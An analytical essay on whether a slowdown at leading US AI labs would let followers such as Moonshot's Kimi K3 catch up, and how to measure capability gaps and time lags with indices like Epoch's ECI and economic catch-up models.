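# Would a Slowdown at Leading US AI Labs Let Followers Catch Up, and How to Tell It from a Follower's Own Advance

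## What the question asks and what must be told apart

Since 2023 the most capable AI models have come from US companies, and Chinese developers have followed some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average Chinese lag at seven months, with a range of four to 14, in a comparison that runs to December 2025. Governments and forecasters want to know whether China, or anyone else, would catch up if the leading US labs slowed down. They also want to recognise when a slowdown is the cause, because a follower can narrow the gap for reasons unrelated to the leader's pace.

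The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard this is. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced the model on July 16, 2026. The next day, Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had caught up with systems that had defined the US frontier only weeks before. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report, "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged by six to eight months.

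Others looked at much the same results and disagreed. The Substack writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind the best US models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed the gap was six months, and the newsletter Interconnects three to five, down from six to nine. Moonshot itself conceded in its announcement that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI. By scaling01's count, Moonshot's published results show Kimi K3 beating Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and Fable 5 on 12.

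The following months did not settle the question, and a reader who relied on the latest headline would have changed their mind three times in five months. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, and that the model had dropped to ninth by mid-September. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October and placed behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the same firm's index, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a Chinese lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

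### Models, tests, leaders and followers

A foundation model is a large neural network that people use for many different tasks. Developers train it at great expense on a large and varied body of text, code and often images. Kimi K3, Claude and GPT are foundation models. Developers give a model's size in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Its developer, Moonshot, publishes its parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run.

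A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Some benchmarks have right answers, like FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Others count votes from people who compare the work of two models and pick the one they prefer. The choice of benchmark can change which model appears to be ahead. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 ranked first in a vote-based test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored about 39 percent, while some US models scored close to 90 percent.

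To address this, several groups combine many benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, and Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

The frontier for a group of developers is the highest capability score that any publicly known model from that group has reached so far. The leader is the developer or country that holds the frontier, and a follower is one that is behind it. These positions can change. When Interconnects ranked the labs in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI came first and Moonshot third. Google DeepMind was seventh, behind two Chinese start-ups, so a large US company was also a follower. By October, Google's new Gemini 4 Argon had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Willison.

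China is the follower most people worry about, but there are others. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* lists Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and developers in Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. At least some of them are further behind than China. In Epoch AI's table, Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scores 134.9, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, scores 139.3.

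### Why anyone needs the answer

The US government has made measuring the gap an official job. According to NIST, the federal standards institute, the president's AI Action Plan directs NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the center must also assess the state of international competition in AI. A policy dilemma underlies this work. As Axios wrote after Kimi K3 appeared, tougher safety rules could slow US labs just as China speeds up. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, also asks how tightly to control access to the best US models and whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US.

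Fortune (2026) expected that Kimi K3 might lead Washington to loosen its controls on US labs, or might embolden those who want to restrict the Chinese industry. Which reaction makes sense depends on why the gap shrank, and the size of the gap alone doesn't show that. If US rules had slowed the leaders, loosening them might help. If Moonshot had mostly copied US models, guarding those models would make more sense. If Moonshot had instead done good research of its own, neither measure would do much.

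Interested parties have strong views on the stakes. Anthropic, which sells models that compete with Moonshot's, describes a future in which Washington leaves loopholes in its chip controls, Chinese firms reach or pass the frontier, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. Interconnects treats the delay between the best closed models and the best open ones as time for society to prepare for dangerous capabilities before everyone has them, and by that measure even nine months is short.

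The size of the gap also matters to forecasters. scaling01 notes that the length of software task an AI model can handle, measured by how long a human would need, has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, a follower four months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader can. Some forecasts are about the gap itself, such as one in the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, on whether a Chinese lab would take the lead. Its test is whether apparent wins on the major leaderboards hold up across coding, reasoning and work with images.

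### Three ways to state a distance

The points gap is the difference between the leader's score and the follower's on one scale at one date. The time lag is how long ago the leader first had the score that the follower has now. Epoch AI reports both for the best open-weight models compared with the best closed ones. Since January 2026, the open models have been behind by 8 points on average on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or four months.

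The forward lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. It can only be forecast, and it can be considerably longer than the time lag. In one article, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind by the calendar but projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest US model in the comparison, in March 2027, almost eight months after Kimi K3 came out.

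The points gap obeys a simple identity. Over any period,

change in points gap = leader's gain − follower's gain.

Suppose the leader and the follower have each been gaining 14 points a year. If the follower speeds up to 18 while the leader stays at 14, the gap shrinks by 4 points in a year. It shrinks by the same amount if the leader slows to 10 while the follower stays at 14. We therefore cannot tell from the change in the gap alone whether the follower sped up or the leader slowed down.

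"Catching up" can mean that the points gap gets smaller, that the time lag gets shorter, or that the follower overtakes. People often switch between these meanings, but one can happen without the others. Suppose the leader scores 160 on the ECI and the follower 153, and the leader has gained 14 points a year until now, the pace Epoch AI found for the ECI frontier after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The other numbers are invented.

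| Situation | Leader | Follower | Points gap | Time lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 160 | 153 | 7 | 6 months |
| In three months, if the leader stands still and the follower gains 14 a year | 160 | 156.5 | 3.5 | 6 months |
| In a year, if the leader gains 28 and the follower 24 | 188 | 177 | 11 | just under 5 months |

In the second row, the points gap has halved but the time lag hasn't changed. The follower draws level three months later, still with a six-month time lag, and any further gain puts it ahead. In the third row, the time lag has shrunk but the points gap has grown, because the leader now gains more points per month. Something like this may have happened in 2026. thezvi granted that Kimi K3 had cut the lag in months but added that "the months are denser now".

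A follower overtakes the leader when the points gap between them closes and reverses, and whether that has happened depends on the scale used. Kimi K3 overtook every US model in front-end coding, but on the ECI even scaling01's most favourable reading put it more than four months behind.

### Four reasons for a shrinking gap

The leader may have slowed, meaning a lasting fall in its rate of gain on a scale that still has room to rise. A leader that already scores 98 percent on a test can gain little there, however fast it improves elsewhere. A few weeks' delay in releasing a finished model does not count, although it looks like a slowdown for a while on a chart of public models. Kimi K3 arrived in such a period. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a month earlier the US government abruptly had Anthropic withdraw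 its Fable and Mythos models. The controls were temporary, according to Fortune, but the government also told OpenAI at first to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. scaling01 suspected that both labs were holding back stronger models because of the legal uncertainty. If so, Kimi K3 was closing in on what the US labs had released, and the labs' actual progress may not have slowed at all.

The follower may instead have made a local advance, which is a gain from its own research, engineering, data or computing power. Interconnects favours this explanation for Kimi K3 and points to changes in the model's architecture. Moonshot says these changes, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability. One of the architectural changes built on ideas that academics had published since late 2024, but it still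 counts as local because the ideas did not come from the leader. Gains from Nvidia chips, even smuggled ones, also count as local because the chips are computing power and the follower has to know how to use them.

A borrowed gain, by contrast, depends on the leader's models, outputs, publications or staff. The extreme case is a product like Fugu Ultra, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, which according to Axios uses US labs' models as interchangeable infrastructure. Sakana claims Mythos-level performance for it. The usual charge against Chinese labs is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of it. Most real cases probably combine borrowing with the follower's own work, since using borrowed material well takes skilled engineers.

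The last possibility is that the measurement misled. No index measures capability perfectly, so the gap that people see is the true gap plus some error, and the error can change too:

change in measured gap = leader's gain − follower's gain + change in error.

Suppose leader and follower both gain 14 points in real ability, but the follower has also learned to do well on the particular tests in the index. The measured gap then shrinks even though the true gap hasn't changed. Kimi K3 gives some reason to worry about this. scaling01 found it less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but four to five months behind on the ECI, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed it well below the best US models in a joint test of hacking ability. Release timing also distorts the measured gap, because a follower that releases a big model twice a year seems to fall behind for months and then leap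 forward in a day.

These explanations do not exclude each other, and for Kimi K3 all four may hold in part. There may also have been less to explain than people thought. thezvi observed that the model's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, which would mean that China had kept its old pace rather than suddenly sped up. The explanations also affect one another. A follower that relies on the leader's advances may well slow down when the leader does, because there is less to borrow, while one that advances by its own work can continue and close the gap. Knowing that the leaders have slowed is therefore not enough to tell whether a follower will catch up.

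The first step is to work out what a slowdown would do to the gap under different assumptions about the follower. The next steps are to measure the gap and correct for distortions, test whether the leading US labs have slowed, and estimate how much of the change in the gap came from the leader and how much from the follower. It makes sense to trace where the follower's gains came from and forecast what happens next only after these steps.

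## Working out what a slowdown would do to the gap

Whether a follower catches up with a slower leader depends mostly on where the follower's progress comes from. A follower that does its own research and one that borrows from the leader can look identical for the first few months after a slowdown, so it helps to work out what to expect in each case before looking at any data.

Suppose a leader has been gaining 14 points a year, about the recent pace of the ECI frontier, and a follower gaining at the same rate is 7 points, or six months, behind. Then suppose the leader slows to 7 points a year and stays at that pace.

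### A follower that does its own research

An independent follower keeps gaining 14 points a year, because nothing it relies on has changed. The gap shrinks by 14 − 7 = 7 points a year, so the follower catches up after 12 months and is 7 points ahead a year later. The time lag stays at six months for the first half-year, because the follower is still reaching scores that the leader passed before it slowed down. The lag then falls to zero over the second half-year.

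This assumes that the follower can keep up its pace where the leader cannot. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, describe one way this could happen between countries. In their model, a country gets better at manufacturing with experience, but by less and less. The leading country does most of the manufacturing, so it learns the most and its lead grows. Then a new technology arrives that is better in the long run but worse at first. The leader's firms ignore it because they are already very good at the old one and pay high wages. Firms in the lagging country have less experience to give up and pay lower wages, so they adopt it. They then improve quickly as they gain experience with the new technology, while the leader's firms improve only slowly with the old one. The paper's historical example is eighteenth-century Holland, which led in shipping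 and banking and left cotton spinning to the poorer English.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for a lagging country to overtake the leader. The wage gap must be large, the new technology must look bad at first to experienced producers, experience with the old technology must be of little use in the new one, and the new technology must end up much better than the old. If every technology has a ceiling and the next one exceeds it, the country that switches is certain to overtake the leader.

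I don't expect the model's conditions to hold between AI labs. In the model, experience belongs to a whole country, so no single firm gains by learning the new technology early. A leading lab keeps much of what it learns and can have one team try an unpromising method. Its engineers and chips would also be useful for the new method. But the model shows how a leader could slow down while a follower speeds up without borrowing from the leader.

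### A follower that only copies

Suppose instead that the follower can do only what the leader could do six months earlier. For the first six months after the slowdown, it is still repeating the leader's fast progress from before the slowdown, so it gains 14 points a year and the gap halves to 3.5 points. Then it reaches the leader's slower period and also drops to 7 points a year, so the gap stays at 3.5 points. The time lag remains six months throughout. Even if the leader stopped completely, this follower would draw level after six months and then stop too.

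Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wrote down this rule for a different problem, the speed at which farmers and firms take up new techniques:

A(t) = T(t − w)

Here T is the best technology known, A is the technology in use, and w is the delay between them. Better-educated managers make w shorter. If T stands for the leader's score and A for the copier's, a change in the leader's pace has no effect on w. So if a pure copier's time lag shrinks, the reason is that it has become quicker at copying, not that the leader has slowed down.

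The idea that followers take the leader's path some years later is much older. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, traced it to Marx and called it a half-truth. Germany did follow England's path in the nineteenth century, but Gerschenkron argued that industrialisation in backward countries often differed from that in advanced ones, in speed and in other ways. According to Barsby's summary in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development* (1969), Gerschenkron held that the further behind a country was when its industrial spurt began, the faster its manufacturing then grew. A follower with a fixed delay would only repeat the leader's past growth, so this pattern requires that being further behind itself makes growth faster.

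### A follower that does both

Nelson and Phelps were also dissatisfied with the fixed delay, because they thought an economy's delay should depend on how profitable the techniques it had yet to adopt were. In their other model, the economy makes up a constant share of the gap each year, so it grows faster when the gap is wider. The gap settles at a size that depends on how fast the best technology advances, and it shrinks towards nothing if that technology stands still. The follower still cannot overtake, because it has no research of its own.

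Adding some gives a more realistic follower. Let it gain *a* points a year by its own work, plus a share *d* of the gap each year by borrowing, or diffusion. Then

change in gap per year = leader's pace − a − d × gap.

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

resting gap = (leader's pace − a) / d.

With a = 7 and d = 1, the follower in the example gains 7 points a year from its own research and 7 from borrowing, for the total of 14 it needs to keep up. The result then depends on how much the leader slows.

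| Leader's new pace (points a year) | Resting gap | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 7 | The gap stays where it is |
| 10 | 3 | The gap shrinks to 3 points and stays there |
| 7 | 0 | The gap halves about every 8 months, but the follower never passes |
| 5 | −2 | The follower passes after about 18 months |
| 0 | −7 | The follower passes after about 8 months |

The times come from solving the equation. Each year, the gap moves a constant share of the remaining distance towards its resting level. For a leader advancing 5 points a year, the gap after t years is −2 + 9e^(−t), which reaches zero when t = ln 4.5, or about 1.5 years.

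The follower overtakes if the resting gap is negative, which happens only when the leader advances more slowly than the follower's own research. Borrowing affects how soon the gap closes, but it can't put the follower ahead, since there is nothing to borrow from a lab that is no longer ahead. Overtaking therefore depends mostly on *a*, which nobody can observe directly.

Tracking only the time lag can also mislead, because the follower at first seems to be losing ground. When the leader drops to 7 points a year, the points gap starts to shrink at once, but the time lag first grows from six months to almost seven, because the follower has slowed a little while still working through scores that the leader passed quickly. After a year, the lag is down to 4.4 months.

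Economic history gives some support to the idea that borrowing slows as a follower gets closer to the leader. In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, Abramovitz (1986) explains that when the leader replaces an old machine, it gains only what engineers have learned since it bought that one. A follower's old machine was out of date even when new, so the follower makes a bigger jump, and the jumps get smaller as it catches up. Abramovitz tested this on labour productivity in 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979. The countries that started lowest grew fastest, with a rank correlation of −0.97 between starting level and later growth (−1 would be a perfect reversal of the order).

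But the same figures show that the followers as a group made no net gain on the United States in more than a century and mostly converged on one another. Chinese AI labs could easily do the same, drawing closer together while their distance from the frontier barely changes.

Abramovitz also warned that the sample contained only countries that had industrialised successfully. A study of catching up in AI that looked only at DeepSeek and Moonshot would have the same problem. He argued that being behind helps only a country that is "technologically backward but socially advanced", with enough education, large-scale organisation and finance to use what it borrows. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) also argue that weak education, poor management and barriers to adoption limit how quickly firms can take up techniques from the frontier. These conditions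 determine *d* in the equation, and a follower can raise it by improving them.

Two other complications make overtaking harder to predict. As Abramovitz points out, the simple theory of catching up doesn't predict any change of leader, yet America overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century. And as a gap narrows, the old leader can start to borrow from the follower. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's parameters, so US labs can study them, and a fuller equation would add some of what they learn to the leader's pace. Even when both sides borrow, the lead can pass back and forth if knowledge crosses borders easily enough, as *Leapfrogging cycles in international competition* (2015) shows in a model of two countries that both innovate and learn from each other.

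### A limit that both labs run into

Training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. This is a common argument for expecting followers to catch up, but cheaper training alone does not close the gap, because the leader benefits too. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of such savings. The access effect lets developers with less money reach a given level. The performance effect lets every developer, including the richest, get further with the same money.

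Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for image recognition every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Suppose the same rate held for a leader and a follower with a quarter of the leader's budget, and that both could use every new algorithm immediately. The follower would match each of the leader's results 18 months later, after two halvings. The lag would stay at 18 months as long as neither budget changed. To an outsider, the follower would look just like a lab copying the leader after a fixed delay, even though it had copied nothing.

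A leading lab that froze its training budget would still advance, but more slowly, because the same money would buy a little more each year. Its lead would shrink if rivals kept raising their budgets. Leading labs have raised theirs very quickly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Pilz and colleagues add that the leading labs publish much less about their methods than they used to, so new algorithms reach others mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs, or independent discovery. Fast-growing budgets and secrecy both widen the lead, and a slowdown caused by smaller budgets would remove only the budget advantage.

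The argument fails when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more could no longer put anyone far ahead. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades for the leader while the access effect continues for everyone else, so smaller developers catch up.

The leader in the example may have slowed because its score is nearing a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 14 points above its present score, and that over those last 14 points each lab's pace in points per year is half the distance it has left. The leader starts at 7 points a year and keeps slowing. The follower does exactly what the leader did, six months later. The gap falls to 2.4 points after a year and 1.5 after two, and keeps shrinking. On a chart this looks like catching up, but the follower's methods are no better than before and it is still six months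 behind.

A shortage, unlike a ceiling, can slow both labs at the same time. If good training data ran out for everyone on the same day, both might drop to 7 points a year. The gap would then stay at 7 points, and the time lag would grow to a year. So if "AI has hit a wall", whether followers catch up depends on whether progress stops at a particular score or slows for everyone on a particular date.

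### When the cases start to look different

The numbers below put the cases side by side. The slowdown starts at month zero in each.

| Follower | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 24 months | Time lag after 12 months | Follower's pace after 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 3.5 | 0 | 7 ahead | none | 14 |
| Copier with six-month delay | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 months | 7 |
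| Half own research, half borrowing | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 4.4 months | 9.6 |
| Shared ceiling | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 6 months | 5.5 |
| Shared shortage | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 months | 7 |

At six months the independent follower and the copier have the same score, gap and pace, so an analyst who saw the gap halve in that time could not tell which one it was. The analyst can tell them apart afterwards, because a copier slows down one lag after the leader does, while an independent follower keeps its pace. By month 12 the independent follower is 3.5 points ahead of where the copier would be.

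That is enough to see in principle, but real data are messier. Labs release major models only every few months, so the result might depend on one or two releases. The lag also varies. Epoch AI's range for China was four to 14 months, so a copier's slowdown could come anywhere in that window.

A copier could also hide its slowdown for a while by copying faster. To keep gaining 14 points a year after month six, it would have to cut its delay by a month every month. The delay would reach zero at month 12, when the copier drew level with the leader. Only its pace after that would show whether it was making any advances of its own.

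The mixed follower is harder to recognise because its rate of progress doesn't drop suddenly. It starts to slow as soon as the gap starts to shrink, but only slightly. In the first six months it gains 6.3 points, where an independent follower gains 7. I doubt any current index could detect a difference that small. After a year or two the difference is large enough to matter, but by then the follower may well have changed its methods or bought more chips.

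A follower that slows one lag after the leader hasn't necessarily been copying, either. If both face the same ceiling, the follower will slow when it reaches the score at which the leader slowed, which also happens one lag later. The cause of the leader's slowdown can help distinguish the two cases. If US safety rules, which wouldn't apply to Moonshot, slowed the US labs and Moonshot's pace fell six months later, borrowing would be the most likely explanation. If every lab slowed at about the same score, it would make sense to check a harder test first.

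### How long a leader could stop

A complete halt, the extreme case of a slowdown, has its own literature because governments might one day agree to one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower during a future period of very fast progress. The period starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering (capability 0) and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field (capability 1). At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

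The follower advances by the same two routes as the mixed follower above:

follower's speed = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The first part is the follower's own research. Its speed starts at *a* and rises for two reasons. The factor e^(γt) stands for research capacity, which doubles every year. The factor φ(F_B)/φ(0) stands for AI's help with AI research, which grows tenfold over the period. The second part is diffusion, through which the follower closes a share δ of the gap each month. Diffusion stops if the follower gets ahead.

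Gan calls the number of months that the leader could halt and still be ahead the catch-up time. If both *a* and δ stay constant, it is

catch-up time = ln(1 + δ × gap / a) / δ.

For the mixed follower in the earlier example, this gives ln 2 years, or 8.3 months, although its time lag is only six months. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower has less and less to borrow as it approaches a leader that has stopped, and by the end it advances only through its own research. The forward lag is therefore six months if the leader keeps gaining 14 points a year and 8.3 months if it stops.

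In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. For this to happen, the follower must close 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and 81 percent of its progress at the start must come from diffusion.

The 12 months China would need to catch up is an input rather than a finding. It comes from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, and the 81 percent is calculated from it. Gan acknowledges this and calls the numbers illustrative. The share also changes a good deal with the assumed lag. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies 94 percent diffusion for a follower four months behind, 80 percent for one six months behind, and 58 percent for one eight months behind.

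Most of the disagreement about a slowdown is over how much of the follower's progress is borrowed. If the share is 80 percent in the earlier example, the follower gains about 2.9 points a year from its own research and 11.1 from borrowing. When the leader slows from 14 points a year to 7, the gap settles at about 2.6 points and the follower never passes the leader. If half of the follower's progress is borrowed, the gap shrinks towards zero, and if none is, the follower passes the leader after a year. In all three cases, the follower was six months behind when the slowdown began, and its scores up to that day were the same.

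Gan models a follower that is very weak at research, with its own work equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. The leader normally spends half of its computing power on capability research. It could cut that to just under 1 percent without losing the lead, though the lead would be so small that it would have almost no time to react to anything. If the leader cuts to 0.5 percent and puts more computing power into safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. If Interconnects is right that Kimi K3 owes its gains mainly to Moonshot's own architecture, Moonshot is stronger at research than this follower, and the leader can slow down less than these figures suggest.

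Gan also reports that a follower six months behind catches a halted leader sooner if it borrows less. It takes 9.1 months when 61 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion, 7.6 months when 41 percent does, and 6.0 months when none does, the same as the independent follower in the earlier example. A follower with the leader's full computing power and no diffusion takes 4.4 months.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for a lead that vanishes so quickly. Diffusion from the leader could have narrowed the gap, but so could a shared ceiling or the follower's own advances. If diffusion was the cause, that is another reason to worry less about safety rules that slow the leader, because a follower that relies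 on borrowing would slow down too.

A long halt is riskier than a short one, even if the follower stops too. In Gan's scenario of an agreed pause, both countries freeze their capabilities but keep adding chips. The visible gap doesn't change. If the follower secretly restarts its research on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it has much more computing power by then.

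## Measuring how far behind a follower is

All of these calculations assume that the gap is known, but published estimates of how far China trails the US in 2026 range from six weeks to eight months. Most of the disagreement comes from a few choices about how to measure the gap, which headlines leave out.

Measuring the gap requires a scale on which both sides have scores and a decision about which models count for each side. Plotting the best score each side has reached by each date gives two lines that rise in steps. The points gap is the vertical distance between the lines, and the time lag is the horizontal distance. Analysts should report both, with a range of uncertainty.

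### What the different scales measure

The simplest scale is the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right. But the same improvement in ability can add many percentage points on one benchmark and very few on another.

The ECI gets around this by estimating the ability behind the scores. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Here the test-takers are models, and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which sets how fast scores rise with ability:

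expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). In WeirdML, models write machine learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The last two columns below apply the formula to the scores of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.

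| Benchmark | Slope | Score at ECI 140 | Score at ECI 150 | Kimi K3 (157.33) | Fable 5 (162.48) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | 72% | 80% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | 92% | 97% |

By this calculation, Fable 5 leads by almost 8 percentage points on WeirdML and by 5 on ARC-AGI, although the difference in ability is the same in both cases. Halfway up the ARC-AGI curve, that difference would produce a lead of 26 percentage points.

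Epoch fits every ability, difficulty and slope together, so it can compare two models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and nobody sets the weights by hand. The drawback of the joint fit is that new results can shift a model's score even if its own data haven't changed, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October, their scores were 169 and 166. At 14 points a year, Astra's 3-point rise equals about two and a half months of progress.

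Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Kimi K3 scores 3.2 percent below Fable 5, but the gap would be 8.2 percent if Epoch had fixed its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150. The essay *General capability* argues more broadly that no scale of AI capability has a true zero. The size of a point is easier to interpret, because when Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of software task a model could complete.

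Arena, the site behind the front-end coding ranking that Kimi K3 topped, turns people's votes into ratings. On the usual Elo scale, borrowed from chess, the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

Kimi K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 in front-end coding means voters should prefer its work about 57 percent of the time. Axios reported that Kimi K3 also finished above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking. Ratings like these measure what people prefer, which may have little to do with skill at hard mathematics or long research tasks. Epoch leaves them out of the ECI because the index's method needs scores between 0 and 1.

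The Artificial Analysis index is an average of benchmark results, weighted by its makers, on a scale from 0 to 100. scaling01 found that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the total. It objected that the index doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is, but still considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness.

A general score can also hide differences between fields. When Lee compared the models, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI overall and in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. A follower could be close on one of these and far behind on another. The ECI is still the best single measure of whether a country is catching up in general, mainly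 because it covers many fields and has a long record of US scores to compare with.

### Kimi K3's lag, step by step

Epoch AI's table of September 1, 2026 has what the calculation needs.

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5 | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5 | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 |
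| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.33 | 154.74–159.70 |

Each of the four US models set a record when it came out. Fable 5 still held the record on July 16, so the gap that day was 162.48 − 157.33 = 5.15 points.

For the time lag, find where 157.33 falls among the US records. It lies between GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out 161 days before Kimi K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 133 days before. Dividing by 30.44 days a month gives a bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months. For a single figure, note that Kimi K3's score is 48 percent of the way from the lower model to the higher one:

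(157.33 − 156.22) / (158.55 − 156.22) = 0.48

The US frontier would have reached that point around February 18 if it had risen steadily between the two releases. That makes the lag 4.9 months.

All the scores must come from the same version of the table. In July, scaling01 used a preliminary score of 155.53 for Kimi K3 and got the same bracket, because the US scores were lower then too. Looking up 155.53 in the September table would give a lag of 6.4 months, which is wrong for both versions.

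The intervals make the estimated lag much less precise. If the US scores are exactly right, the lag is 7.3 months if Kimi K3's true score is at the bottom of its interval and 3.8 months if it is at the top. The US scores are also uncertain. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 90 percent interval for the gap between Kimi K3 and Fable 5 would run from about 1.2 to 9.3 points. Kimi K3 would have about a 2 percent chance of being the stronger model, even though the two models' intervals overlap slightly.

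The errors in the two scores are probably not independent, because the models were tested on many of the same benchmarks. If a benchmark is harder than Epoch estimates, both scores are off in the same direction, so the difference between them changes less. It is better to re-estimate the whole index many times on resampled data and compare the two models within each run. The September intervals come from 500 such runs.

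*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents Epoch's replacement for this, which gives a probability distribution for each model's ability and allows direct comparisons. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a 99 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, although their October scores were only 3 points apart. The curve in the formula never reaches 100 percent, so Epoch has to count a perfect score as something slightly lower. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) finds that this choice affects the new method's results.

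### Which models and which day

Two of the US models that score close to Kimi K3, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, use extra computing power on each answer. Leaving out OpenAI's Pro versions puts Kimi K3 between the standard GPT-5.4 (156.49, March 5) and GPT-5.5 (158.67, April 23), and the lag drops from 4.9 to 3.7 months. The points gap to Fable 5 stays the same, because Fable 5 is not a Pro version. The Pro versions belong in a comparison of the best that each country can do, but a business choosing between models at similar prices might reasonably ignore them.

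Models with restricted access raise a similar problem. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, but its employees had been able to use a version since February 24. scaling01 estimated the model's ECI at 161. Including it from April doesn't change Kimi K3's bracket, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed Kimi K3's score in March. Including it from February only raises the lower end of the bracket from 4.4 to 4.7 months. The choice of date could matter more for a stronger follower.

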